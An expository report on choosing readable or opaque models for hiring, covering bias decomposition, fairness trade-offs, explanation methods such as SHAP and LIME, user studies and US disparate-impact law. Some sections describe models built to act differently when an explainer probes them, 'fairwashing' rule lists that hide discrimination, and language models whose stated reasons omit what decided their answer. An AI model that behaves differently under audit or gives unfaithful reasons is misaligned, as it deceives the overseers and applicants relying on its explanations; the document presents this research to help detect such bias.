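The input with the smallest weight causes more than half the gap. If the firm had looked only at the weights, it would have examined the reasoning test first. Rottman and colleagues use the same calculation, weight times difference in group means, for each of their predictors.

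The firm can then calculate the effect of removing the questionnaire. If each pair of inputs correlates .30, as in the earlier example, the full score has a standard deviation of .75, so the gap of .29 is .39 standard deviations. Without the questionnaire, and with the other weights refitted, the gap is .20 standard deviations. If a fifth of native speakers pass the cut-off, removing the questionnaire raises the selection-rate ratio from .55 to .75 and lowers validity from .45 to .44. It might be better to keep the questionnaire and rewrite the idioms. The firm can consider this only because it knows where the gap comes from.

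A split like this has one answer only when the model adds its inputs together. Suppose a model multiplies the reasoning score by the interview mark. A typical applicant in one group has 3 for reasoning and 4 for the interview, which gives 12, and a typical applicant in the other has 2 and 3, which gives 6. An analyst can divide the gap of 6 between the inputs by changing one at a time, but the result depends on the order. Lowering reasoning from 3 to 2 first takes the score from 12 to 8, so reasoning accounts for 4 points and the interview for 2. Lowering the interview mark from 4 to 3 first takes the score from 12 to 9, so each input accounts for 3.

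Neither order is more correct. The analyst can average the two results, which gives 3.5 and 2.5, and SHAP divides up predictions on this principle. But the average is a convention, and another method may split the same prediction differently. A forest has interactions among many inputs, and just 20 inputs can be changed in more than two billion billion orders.

Even an exact split of the gap among the inputs shows only how the formula produces it. When two inputs overlap heavily, a small change in the data can shift weight from one to the other, which also changes each one's share of the gap. The calculation does not explain why late learners score lower on the questionnaire, so the firm still needs the content review.

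The best-known case of a fault found in a model's learned preferences is Amazon's experimental résumé-rating tool. In October 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that the company had abandoned the tool, which rated résumés from one to five stars. Amazon had trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

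With star ratings alone, Amazon could have seen that women scored lower for technical jobs, but not whether this reflected their experience or something irrelevant. Because the models gave weight to particular terms, engineers could identify which ones counted against women, and nobody could defend a penalty for "women's" as related to the job. A model can learn such a penalty without being given applicants' sex. Rottman and colleagues describe how the phrase "my husband" could become a useful predictor if managers rated women higher than men, because most people who use it are women.

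Amazon neutralised the terms it had found, but it had no guarantee that the models would not sort candidates by other terms, and it disbanded the team. The models recognised about 50,000 terms, and a word like "executed" looks harmless on a list. Engineers could have checked all the inputs of a ten-input model.

### Querying a model that nobody can read

A tester who cannot follow a model's calculation can still change an application and score it again. An employer could replace "women's chess club" with "chess club" in 1,000 résumés and record how the scores change. Rhea and colleagues similarly submitted the same résumé in two file formats.

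Human judgement is much harder to test in this way. A recruiter who sees the same résumé twice may remember it, or may be more tired the second time. Researchers therefore send invented applications to many employers and compare the average responses. The largest such study, by Kline, Rose and Walters, used 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. It can estimate how often employers favour one kind of name over another, but not whether a particular applicant would have got an interview under a different name.

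If an algorithm always returns the same score for the same input, researchers can find out how it would have scored a person for jobs they never applied for. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run this test on a random sample of applicants. The final data covered 939 people and 495 models, and every person received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. In the real application data, 4% of the people who had applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce. The simulation suggests that these people were suitable for some jobs, though they might have had to apply much more widely to get past the screening.

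Queries reveal only the effects of changes that a tester thinks to make, and a tester would probably try "women's" but probably not "executed". A model may also not directly use anything that marks a person's group. The pymetrics games did not ask about race, so a tester had nothing to swap, yet 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Being able to query an algorithm is a good reason to prefer it to an unrecorded human judgement, but not a reason to prefer an opaque algorithm to a readable one, because a tester can query both.

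### What simplification can cost

A readable model allows every test that an opaque one does and some others, so it has the advantage so far. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can itself harm a disadvantaged group.

In their theory, each applicant has a set of yes-or-no features and a true value to the employer, which depends on those features but not on the applicant's group. Members of the disadvantaged group are less likely to have the features associated with high value. A simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. Dropping a variable or using a short decision tree groups applicants in this way. At least one cell must contain applicants with different true values, since otherwise the model would not be a simplification.

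Suppose 100 applicants from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group pass a reasoning test. Those who also do well on a work sample will earn a rating of 4, and the others will earn a 3. Sixty of the advantaged applicants do well on the work sample, as do 30 of the disadvantaged applicants. To keep its model simple, the firm ignores the work sample and gives all 200 applicants the same score, their average rating of 3.45.

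Before the simplification, the firm had no reason to consider an applicant's group, because the test and the work sample gave it all the relevant information. Afterwards, advantaged applicants who pass the test have an average rating of 3.6 and disadvantaged ones 3.3, so a firm that cares only about ratings has a reason to favour advantaged applicants. The 30 disadvantaged applicants with good work samples lose most, because they can no longer show them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simplification of this type that ignores group creates this incentive. They see a real-world parallel in laws that stop employers asking about criminal records. Agan and Starr found in a field experiment that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, possibly because employers who could not see a record used race to guess who had one.

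Their other theorem is that there is always a more complex rule that does at least as well as the simple one on both the quality of hires and the disadvantaged group's share of them, however many people the firm hires, and strictly better on both for some number of hires. If the firm has 30 vacancies and picks at random among the 200, it hires 15 disadvantaged applicants on average, and the average rating is 3.45. If it instead takes the 30 disadvantaged applicants with good work samples first, all its hires are from the disadvantaged group and the average rating is 4.

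That improvement depends on using group membership. If the firm ranks by work sample without regard to group, the average rating again rises to 4, but only a third of the people at the top are disadvantaged, so the expected number of disadvantaged people among the 30 hires falls from 15 to 10. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow the better rule to use group membership, partly on the grounds that the group need not be legally protected and could be people from poor districts, whom many universities already favour. An American employer generally cannot put race or sex into a score, so the theorem does not guarantee that such an employer can achieve both gains.

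The theorem also does not favour opaque models as such. The better rule in the example is one sentence long and easy to follow. A weighted sum that uses every available score does not group people into cells, so the theorem does not cover it. Large trees and forests do group people, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that standard precautions against overfitting simplify models too. The theory also assumes that each applicant's true value is known. A real firm has only supervisors' ratings, and a more complex model will copy any bias in them more closely.

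For an employer, the theorem is mainly a warning about discarding information. If late learners of English score low on the questionnaire because of its idioms, dropping it helps them. If they are in fact that much less conscientious, the full score rightly differs by .29 between the groups, while the score without the questionnaire differs by only .14. A firm that dropped the questionnaire could then improve its predictions by knowing an applicant's first language, so it would have an incentive to ask.

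### Adjusting a model to narrow the gap

Developers can also build a model with a smaller gap from the start. Rottman and colleagues, who all worked for HireVue, tested two ways of doing this on the interviews of 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs. The employer had ratings of teaching quality for the 13,518 it hired. The researchers inferred applicants' sex, ethnicity and age from names and video stills, so some of their group labels are wrong.

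One method removes predictors. At each round it ranks them by how much they add to group gaps relative to their effect on predictions, drops the worst 100 and refits the model. The other method keeps all the predictors and changes what the model minimises:

cost = prediction error + α × size of the weights + β × squared differences between group averages

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary ridge regression. Raising β increases the penalty on a gap between groups, so the fitting process shifts weight away from predictors that widen it. Neither method uses an applicant's group to score them.

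| Model | Validity | Black–white gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | .556 | .62 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | .509 | .34 |
| 4,000 predictors removed | .418 | .07 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | .543 | .41 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | .482 | .05 |

The penalty clearly works better. A small penalty cut the gap by a third and lowered validity by .013, a drop within the range of chance. A large one nearly closed the gap but lowered validity by .074. All the validities are far above the .24 that Liff and colleagues found for interview scores, so other employers should not expect to start from .556. They are more likely to see the same pattern, in which the first reductions in the gap lower validity only a little and later ones lower it more.

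Adjusting the model to close the gap in scores leaves the gap in ratings unchanged. Black teachers' ratings averaged .44 standard deviations below white teachers'. With the unadjusted model, the gap in scores accounts for about .556 × .62 = .34 of that, which leaves .10 unexplained. With the largest penalty, it accounts for .482 × .05 = .02, which leaves about .42. By Cleary's definition, the adjusted model overpredicts for Black teachers by a wide margin. Whether this is a defect depends on the ratings, which came from a single question about how good the teacher seemed. If the raters were biased against Black teachers, the adjusted scores may be closer to the truth than the ratings are.

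Zhang and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. They consider an algorithm that must keep the selection-rate ratio above some limit while choosing the people with the highest expected ratings. It may use race while it learns but not when it scores applicants. They show that the best such algorithm ranks people by

expected rating + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group, given the person's scores

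where λ grows as the limit becomes stricter. Minority applicants get a larger bonus on average, so the scores have predictive bias unless the limit required no adjustment in the first place or an applicant's scores contain no information about race.

The bonus, which is meant to help minority applicants, lowers the ranking of some of them because it goes to people whose scores resemble those of a typical minority applicant. Suppose λ is .5. A minority applicant with excellent test scores has an expected rating of 3.9, but only 10% of people with such scores belong to the minority group, so the total is 3.9 + .5 × .10 = 3.95. A majority applicant with weaker scores has an expected rating of 3.7, but 60% of people with those scores belong to the minority group, so the total is 3.7 + .5 × .60 = 4.00, which puts the majority applicant ahead.

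Zhang and colleagues found significant predictive bias in 90% of 4,320 simulated hiring rounds, which used different algorithms, limits and sample sizes. In one set of simulations, raising the required ratio from .3 to .7 lowered validity from .48 to .37. At .7, more than a fifth of the minority applicants whom an unadjusted model would have selected were rejected, although minority applicants as a group gained. Predictive bias also appeared in data from a Fortune 500 company's entry-level tests, but it was smaller because the groups differed less.

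Zhang and colleagues blame part of the problem on complexity. If a regression gave a cognitive test a negative weight, they argue, a psychologist would notice and question the test, but in a network with millions of parameters the same distortion could go unnoticed. An employer could still detect the bias by running the Cleary regression on scores and ratings alone. To see which applicants the adjustment had moved down, and why, it would have to compare the model with an unadjusted version. Zhang and colleagues are also cautious about decision trees, which computer scientists usually consider readable. A tree can apply different tests and cut-offs to two applicants, and nobody knows how well an employer could defend that.

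Changing the training data has a weaker effect. In a second study in the same article, researchers used interview transcripts and questionnaires from 2,501 applicants to predict an employer's screening decisions. They added copies or synthetic versions of successful Black and Hispanic applicants until every group had the same success rate in the training data. For the most accurate model, the ratio of Black to white selection rates rose from .715 to .747, still below four-fifths, and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. Because the models were copying past screening decisions, an employer cannot tell from this result whether it would have hired better or worse people.

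None of these trade-offs requires an opaque model. A third study in the article presents an online tool that finds the best weights for up to three goals, such as performance, diversity and cost, and its output is an ordinary weighted sum. If the call-centre firm lowered the weight on reasoning from .5 to .3 and kept the others the same, validity would fall from .45 to about .44. Anyone who reads the formula can see what the firm changed, and the firm can run the Cleary test on the new scores.

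## Experiments on explaining opaque models to people

A firm can trace a gap between groups to one questionnaire if it uses a weighted sum but not if it uses a forest, so the forest's vendor may offer a post hoc explanation instead. The explanation helps only if it describes the forest correctly and its readers draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested both conditions, though more often with loans, house prices and criminal records than with job applications.

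### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP starts from the average score that the model gives to a comparison group. It then divides the difference between that average and one applicant's score among the inputs. Suppose the call-centre firm's model predicts ratings from two yes-or-no facts:

| | Poor interview | Good interview |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reasoning | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Strong reasoning | 3.4 | 3.8 |

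If a quarter of the comparison group falls in each cell, the average score is 3.3. Ana has strong reasoning and a good interview, so she scores 3.8, and SHAP divides the extra 0.5 between these two facts. It adds them one at a time, averaging over any fact not yet added. With reasoning first, her expected score rises from 3.3 to 3.6, the average of the bottom row, and the interview then adds 0.2. With the interview first, her expected score rises only to 3.4, and reasoning then adds 0.4. Averaging the two orders gives reasoning a credit of 0.35 and the interview 0.15.

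The credits always add up to the difference from the average score, but they are easy to misread. Ben has weak reasoning and a good interview. He scores 3.0, which is 0.3 below average, and SHAP gives −0.35 to his reasoning and +0.05 to his interview. The model would have given him 3.0 however the interview went, but Ben would conclude from the +0.05 that it helped him slightly. SHAP credits his interview because good interviews help applicants with strong reasoning.

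The credits also depend on the comparison group. Suppose the firm compares Ana with its current staff. All of them have strong reasoning, and half interviewed well. Their average score is 3.6, so Ana's reasoning now gets no credit and her interview gets 0.2. Both sets of credits are correct SHAP values for the same score from the same model.

Most models have too many inputs to try every order, so a common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the credits. It replaces some of the real applicant's inputs with values from the comparison group, then uses the model to score the resulting artificial applicants. LIME, another popular method, makes artificial applicants by adding random noise to the inputs. Each method fits a weighted sum to the model's scores for its artificial applicants and reports the weights as the explanation.

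### Explanations that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method but favoured approval according to another.

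The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several models and data sets. One data set described defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, had labelled high or low risk. It had only seven inputs, yet when the methods explained a neural network's predictions, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the most important words. Disagreement was generally at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression.

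Two explanations can disagree and both be correct, as Ana's two sets of credits are. But an employer has to choose one, and the researchers found no accepted way to choose. In a second study, they showed data scientists and graduate students pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

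A dishonest organisation can mislead people by choosing which explanation to give them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to another group, or it could hide the discrimination by saying they would have got it if their income were doubled.

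### Hiding discrimination from an explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models designed to deceive these explanation methods. LIME and SHAP mostly query a model with artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. Each deceptive model used a detector to guess whether a record was real, then applied a discriminatory rule to records that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest. As a result, LIME and SHAP mostly explained the harmless rule.

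In data on 6,172 Florida defendants, the discriminatory rule labelled every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, while the harmless rule used a made-up input unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up input first for every defendant in the test group, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. The disguised model made the same decisions as the discriminatory rule for all the test defendants in the LIME version and for 91% in the SHAP version. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) looks for explanation methods that resist this kind of attack.

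An auditor with the real decisions would have caught this model immediately by comparing the selection rates for the two groups. An explanation is a poor substitute for the selection-rate ratio, which is calculated from real applicants. The attack requires deliberate fraud, which most vendors have no reason to attempt, but the weakness it exploits also affects explanations of models built in good faith. An explanation method may have a hiring model score a 20-year-old with 25 years' experience. The training data contain nobody like that, so the score may be close to arbitrary, yet it still affects the explanation.

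A company can also keep its model unchanged and give a misleading explanation of it. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained random forests on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 and on Florida criminal records to predict reoffending. They then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated each forest's decisions but treated groups more equally than the forest did.

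| Data | Gap between groups, forest | Gap between groups, rule list | Same prediction as the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | .13 | .058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | .17 | .080 | 74.8% |

The gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. A company accused of sex discrimination could publish the first rule list as an explanation of its forest. The list would match the forest's predictions for ten people in eleven but show less than half of the real gap. The search exploits the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit about equally well, so the company can pick the rule list that suits it.

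Explaining one decision is easier still, because the rules have to match the forest only for that person. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the forest had predicted to be low earners, in cases where it treated women worse than similar men. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no gap between men and women among people like her.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that a doctored explanation built for one set of people can also fit later decisions about others, so waiting for new cases may not expose it. A better check is to calculate the gap from the forest's own decisions. If the company used the rule list itself to make decisions, the published account would be correct for everyone. This is a large part of why Rudin wants organisations to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

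Campion thinks concerns about explainability may be exaggerated. He argues that nearly every kind of machine learning can show what it measures and how much weight each variable gets. He says even transformers produce descriptive labels for the features they score, and SHAP plots show the direction and strength of each variable's influence. He accepts that a manager may have to read thousands of words and phrases, but thinks a couple of hours is enough.

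Campion is right about word counts, because the words on the list are the model's actual inputs. The evidence is against him for transformers. Their labels and plots come from a further step of analysis, and Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement between explanation methods on text than on tables of data. Campion also recommends checking a model's scores against established tests, interview ratings and job performance. This is sound for any model, but it shows what the scores measure on average, not why one applicant got a low score.

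### Whether readable models help people

A weighted sum avoids these problems, but people may still use its formula poorly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a regression model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the formula and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and, apart from one unusual case, the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

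In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people did better with any version of the model than with none, but they would have done better still by accepting its predictions unchanged.

The last two apartments were included to test whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000, corrected this error less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

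The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. An employer could likewise have recruiters judge applicants before they see a score, and flag unusual records.

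These experiments measured whether people notice that a model is wrong about one case. Someone who audits the model itself has more time and is answering a different question. For example, a housing specialist who read the formula could object to its value of $350,000 per bathroom without seeing any apartments.

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, compared a readable model with explanations of an opaque one. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter got no explanation, and a quarter saw a points table that showed the whole of a simple model. The rest were told that a neural network had made the decision, and were given either SHAP values or a statement of how much the amount or length of the loan would have to change for approval. The two models were about equally accurate (AUC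 .8). Participants then answered two questions on each of three topics.

| Explanation | Which facts helped or hurt | What to change | Result for a different application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| SHAP credits | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Changes needed | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

The figures are average numbers of correct answers out of two. SHAP credits show which facts counted for and against a person, and they helped people identify those facts. They did not help people work out what to change, although people who saw them felt more able to do so than people given no explanation. Ben would make the same mistake if he tried to raise his score by practising interviews. Compared with people given no explanation, those told which changes were needed were worse at predicting the results of other applications, perhaps because they considered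 only the two facts mentioned.

The test rewarded people for spotting odd behaviour. One correct answer was to ask for a larger loan, €3,500, which few people would guess. The points table showed this, so a customer or regulator could ask whether the bank had a good reason for it. The experiment covered one loan application, and the differences might be smaller in other cases.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared two readable and two opaque types of model, which predicted which Portuguese students would fail and estimated house prices in King County, Washington. Participants had to anticipate a model's output and name the input that mattered most to it. The readable models had no significant advantage, and people did best on both tasks with an opaque model, with or without SHAP explanations.

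One reason was that people misread the readable models. When they saw a diagram of a decision tree, they often named the input at the top as the most important even when it was not. Bell and colleagues also set out to measure whether people knew what a model does, rather than how it does it. SHAP credits help answer questions like which input is most important, and in John-Mathews's experiment people who had them also did well on a similar question. His points table had an advantage when people had to work out a new result.

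The opaque models were more accurate only when Bell and colleagues counted correct predictions among the 25% of cases ranked highest. This matters for selection because an employer that hires a quarter of its applicants cares most about the top of the list, and a comparison of overall accuracy could miss such a gain.

### Discrimination through a proxy

A proxy is an input that partly reveals a person's group, as attending a women's college reveals sex. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help people notice discrimination through proxies. They showed 350 people profiles of loan applicants with a model's prediction of whether each would repay on time. They had trained the model to be biased against women. Some versions used the applicant's sex, and others used the applicant's university and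 counted women's colleges against them. Among the first ten applicants each person saw, the model approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

Explanations made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used sex directly, but made no significant difference when it used the university. In both versions, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. The explanations seem to have given people a reason to accept the model's decisions even when they thought the model was unfair.

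The explanations were accurate, because the model was a logistic regression and the researchers calculated each input's influence directly from its weights. People still missed the proxy. A recruiter reading an interpretable model would miss it too if they did not recognise the colleges. The Amazon engineers could spot the penalty for "women's" because the word named the group.

The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths test, and told some of them which colleges mostly had female students. People given both facts but no explanations recognised the unfairness, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. Those who also saw explanations approved more women. People needed the selection rates to know that something was wrong, the link between college and sex to find the source, and the explanations to see which applicants were affected. An employer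 that gives recruiters only the explanations may make their decisions less fair.

### Recruiters and other professionals

Recruiters may want explanations to help them defend their decisions rather than to find faults. In interviews for *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), they wanted the strongest arguments for a match placed first, so that they could justify it to a client or supervisor. One liked the idea of having a graph to show in meetings. An explanation that suits this purpose will leave out the reasons to doubt a match.

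*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment in which some counsellors saw an algorithm's assessments with SHAP explanations and others saw only the assessments. The researchers expected counsellors to trust an assessment more when its explanation matched their own beliefs about what causes the outcome. They found evidence of this, and conclude that it gives counsellors unwarranted confidence in some assessments over others. Similarly, a recruiter who believes that job-hoppers make bad employees might trust a low score more because SHAP attributes it to three short jobs, though SHAP gives no evidence that short jobs cause poor performance.

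In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), 410 HR managers in Germany compared a plain recruiting dashboard with versions that listed important features, described what would change a ranking or summarised the model's criteria. Their knowledge of AI influenced how helpful, trustworthy and accessible they found the explanations. John-Mathews's results show why such impressions are weak evidence of understanding.

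In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers could find bias in a system that suggests vacancies. Participants used a dashboard showing how often the system suggested vacancies to different groups, along with three other fairness measures. The data described 10,000 invented candidates, with biases by age, sex and language fluency built in. Most participants identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer did better. Yet participants' median score on a test of how the measures worked was only 43%, compared with 40% before they used the dashboard, and HR employees did no better than job seekers.

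This result is more encouraging than those for SHAP, and it came from a tool that reports results by group and does not need to explain the model. But the participants' poor grasp of the measures would matter if they had to decide which measure should count or whether a gap was large enough to act on.

### Reasons given by language models

The reasons a language model gives for its scores are easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but they can misrepresent the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not.

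In the paper's example, a model judges which of two candidates is better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A is a highly intelligent, compassionate man of 54. Candidate B is a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. The model favours B by 74% to 26%. If it explained its choice only in terms of compassion and problem-solving, a recruiter could not tell whether age or sex had affected the answer. If deleting the ages changed the percentages, an explanation that never mentioned age would be incomplete.

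Checking a model's stated reasons against the résumé will not show whether those reasons decided the outcome. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening by language models, tests whether a model's assessments and reasons are consistent with the résumé, and makes clear that this does not establish what happened inside the model. If a model rejects one applicant for lacking call-centre experience and accepts another who also lacks it, the stated reason is true of the first applicant's résumé, but something else made the difference. The employer would have to compare the two cases to find this out.

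### Readable rules for some, an opaque score for others

An employer can use a hybrid model, which applies short rules to the people they fit and sends the rest to an opaque model. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example that predicts reoffending. It predicts that defendants aged 30 or over with three or fewer earlier crimes will not reoffend, and that those aged 24 to 30 with more than five will. It uses a random forest for everyone else.

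A hybrid model's rules can cover one group more than another. Suppose a call-centre firm's rules cover 70% of native speakers and 40% of late learners of English. Most native speakers could then see exactly why they were rejected, while most late learners would get only a post hoc explanation. The researchers call the difference, here 30 percentage points, the interpretability coverage disparity. This disparity does not depend on who gets the job, so a hybrid model could have equal selection rates and still give one group far fewer readable decisions.

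The researchers tested four ways of building hybrid models on three data sets, covering criminal records, income and employment. For each setting, they refitted the model to 1,000 random resamples of the data and kept the models that were nearly as accurate as the original. The gap between groups in the share of people covered by the rules was usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people overall, which is also when a hybrid is most useful. In several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, with the rules covering almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With one method, African-American defendants generally got readable decisions less often than other defendants.

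Models with nearly equal accuracy also differed in which individuals the rules covered. Whether a person got a readable decision could therefore depend on which of these models the developer happened to choose.

The researchers then changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a disparity above five points in the training data. The disparity also fell sharply for new people, while accuracy hardly changed and the rule lists grew only slightly longer. Gaps between groups in the predictions often narrowed too. The choice of which individuals got a readable decision remained no less arbitrary. An employer that buys a hybrid model can check the disparity by counting how many applicants in each group the rules covered.

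## What professional standards and the law require

SIOP's January 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments contain the most detailed professional advice on choosing an algorithm for hiring. SIOP recommends that developers explain and justify their choice of algorithm and describe how to interpret it. Where several algorithms would be suitable, developers should also document how the choice affects validity and fairness. The call-centre firm would therefore record the out-of-sample validity and selection-rate ratio of the weighted sum, the elastic net and the forest, along with its reason for picking the forest.

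SIOP cannot enforce this advice, and it does not specify how much more valid a complex model must be to justify its use. A firm that wrote "we chose the random forest because its validity was .01 higher" would have followed the advice. That record would still be useful to an auditor or a rejected applicant, who could see that an interpretable model had come within .01.

*Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins* presented SIOP's position to the EEOC soon after the recommendations came out. Tippins wants the documentation to show how developers selected the algorithm, built the model and turned it into an assessment, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the calculations. She also sees problems that mainly affect machine learning. Its developers often report average prediction errors, while psychologists report correlations, so an employer may be unable to compare a vendor's random forest with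 an ordinary test until someone converts the figures. Some products update their algorithm whenever new data arrive, so two applicants for the same job may get scores from different models, and the evidence for the first model may not hold for the second.

Tippins also argues that a correlation with job performance is not enough to show that a tool is relevant to the job. Employers should analyse the job, identify the skills it needs and check that the tool covers them. This check is easy for a weighted sum of three scales and hard for a model with thousands of predictors, none designed to measure a particular skill. She adds that employers should not read a score as a prediction of performance if the algorithm only learned to pick out applicants who resemble "good" employees. The pymetrics models learned to tell a client's current employees from other people, so they would need separate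 evidence that their scores predict performance.

A year before the recommendations, SIOP (2022) listed five minimum requirements for AI-based assessments, all of which an opaque model can meet. Assessments should produce fair, consistent scores that accurately predict performance, their content should relate clearly to the job, and developers should document every step for auditors.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

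Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black than white workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that Duke Power had broken the law even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, using "disparate impact" to mean adverse impact. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

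A plaintiff, the person who sues, must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. Suppose most of the call-centre firm's applicants who learned English late were born abroad, so a gap in their selection rate could support a claim about national origin. With the full weighted sum, 20% of native speakers and 11% of late learners pass. If the firm used a forest instead, the plaintiff might be unable to say which input caused the gap. That should not end the case, because under the statute a plaintiff who shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis can challenge the process as a whole.

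The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A primer by the National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, gives the example of a policy that predicts who will perform well. The firm's score has a validity of .45, so it has good evidence for this. The firm does not have to show that its model predicts better than a simpler one, because this step compares the tool with the job. A random forest with a validity of .30 would pass just as easily even if a weighted sum also had a validity of .30.

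If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A simpler model could be that alternative, but only if it narrows the gap in selection rates between groups. Being easier to audit than the forest would not be enough.

One possible alternative is to drop the firm's conscientiousness questionnaire, which contains English idioms. This would make the score simpler and fairer, raising the share of late learners who pass from 11% to 15% while lowering validity from .45 to .44. With the weighted sum, the plaintiff's expert can find this alternative by multiplying weights by group differences. With the forest, the expert would have to refit the model many times, leaving out different inputs, and would need records that only the firm or its vendor holds.

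### How close an alternative has to be

Whether a loss of .01 in validity is acceptable depends on the standard. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, employers should use the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid", and a validation study should include a search for suitable alternatives. The Guidelines give no number for "substantially", and Tippins uses a similar phrase, also without a number.

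A numerical standard would be hard to apply anyway. If the firm compared the two scores on 800 employees, the difference in validity would be .014 before rounding, with a standard error of about .008. The data would be consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of .03. The firm could argue in court that its score was better, and the plaintiff could answer that nobody had shown this, so the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

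The plaintiff also has to show that the employer refused the alternative. An employer that never looked for one can argue that it had nothing to refuse. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) proposes to close this gap by giving companies a duty to make a reasonable search for alternatives before they use a model. Different models can perform about equally well on the same task (the Rashomon effect), so a company that trains one model and stops has probably passed over others that perform nearly as well with smaller group differences. Black and colleagues place the duty on companies because they, unlike plaintiffs, have the data and can easily change the design at that stage.

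One way to search for a less discriminatory model is to penalize group gaps, as the HireVue researchers did. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) offers lenders another. It uses integer programming, a way of finding the best solution without trying every possibility, to search among weighted sums for the one with the smallest group gap at a set level of performance. Because these models are simple, the search can in principle establish that no better one exists, whereas a developer who retrains a neural network 50 times can report only that none of the 50 was better.

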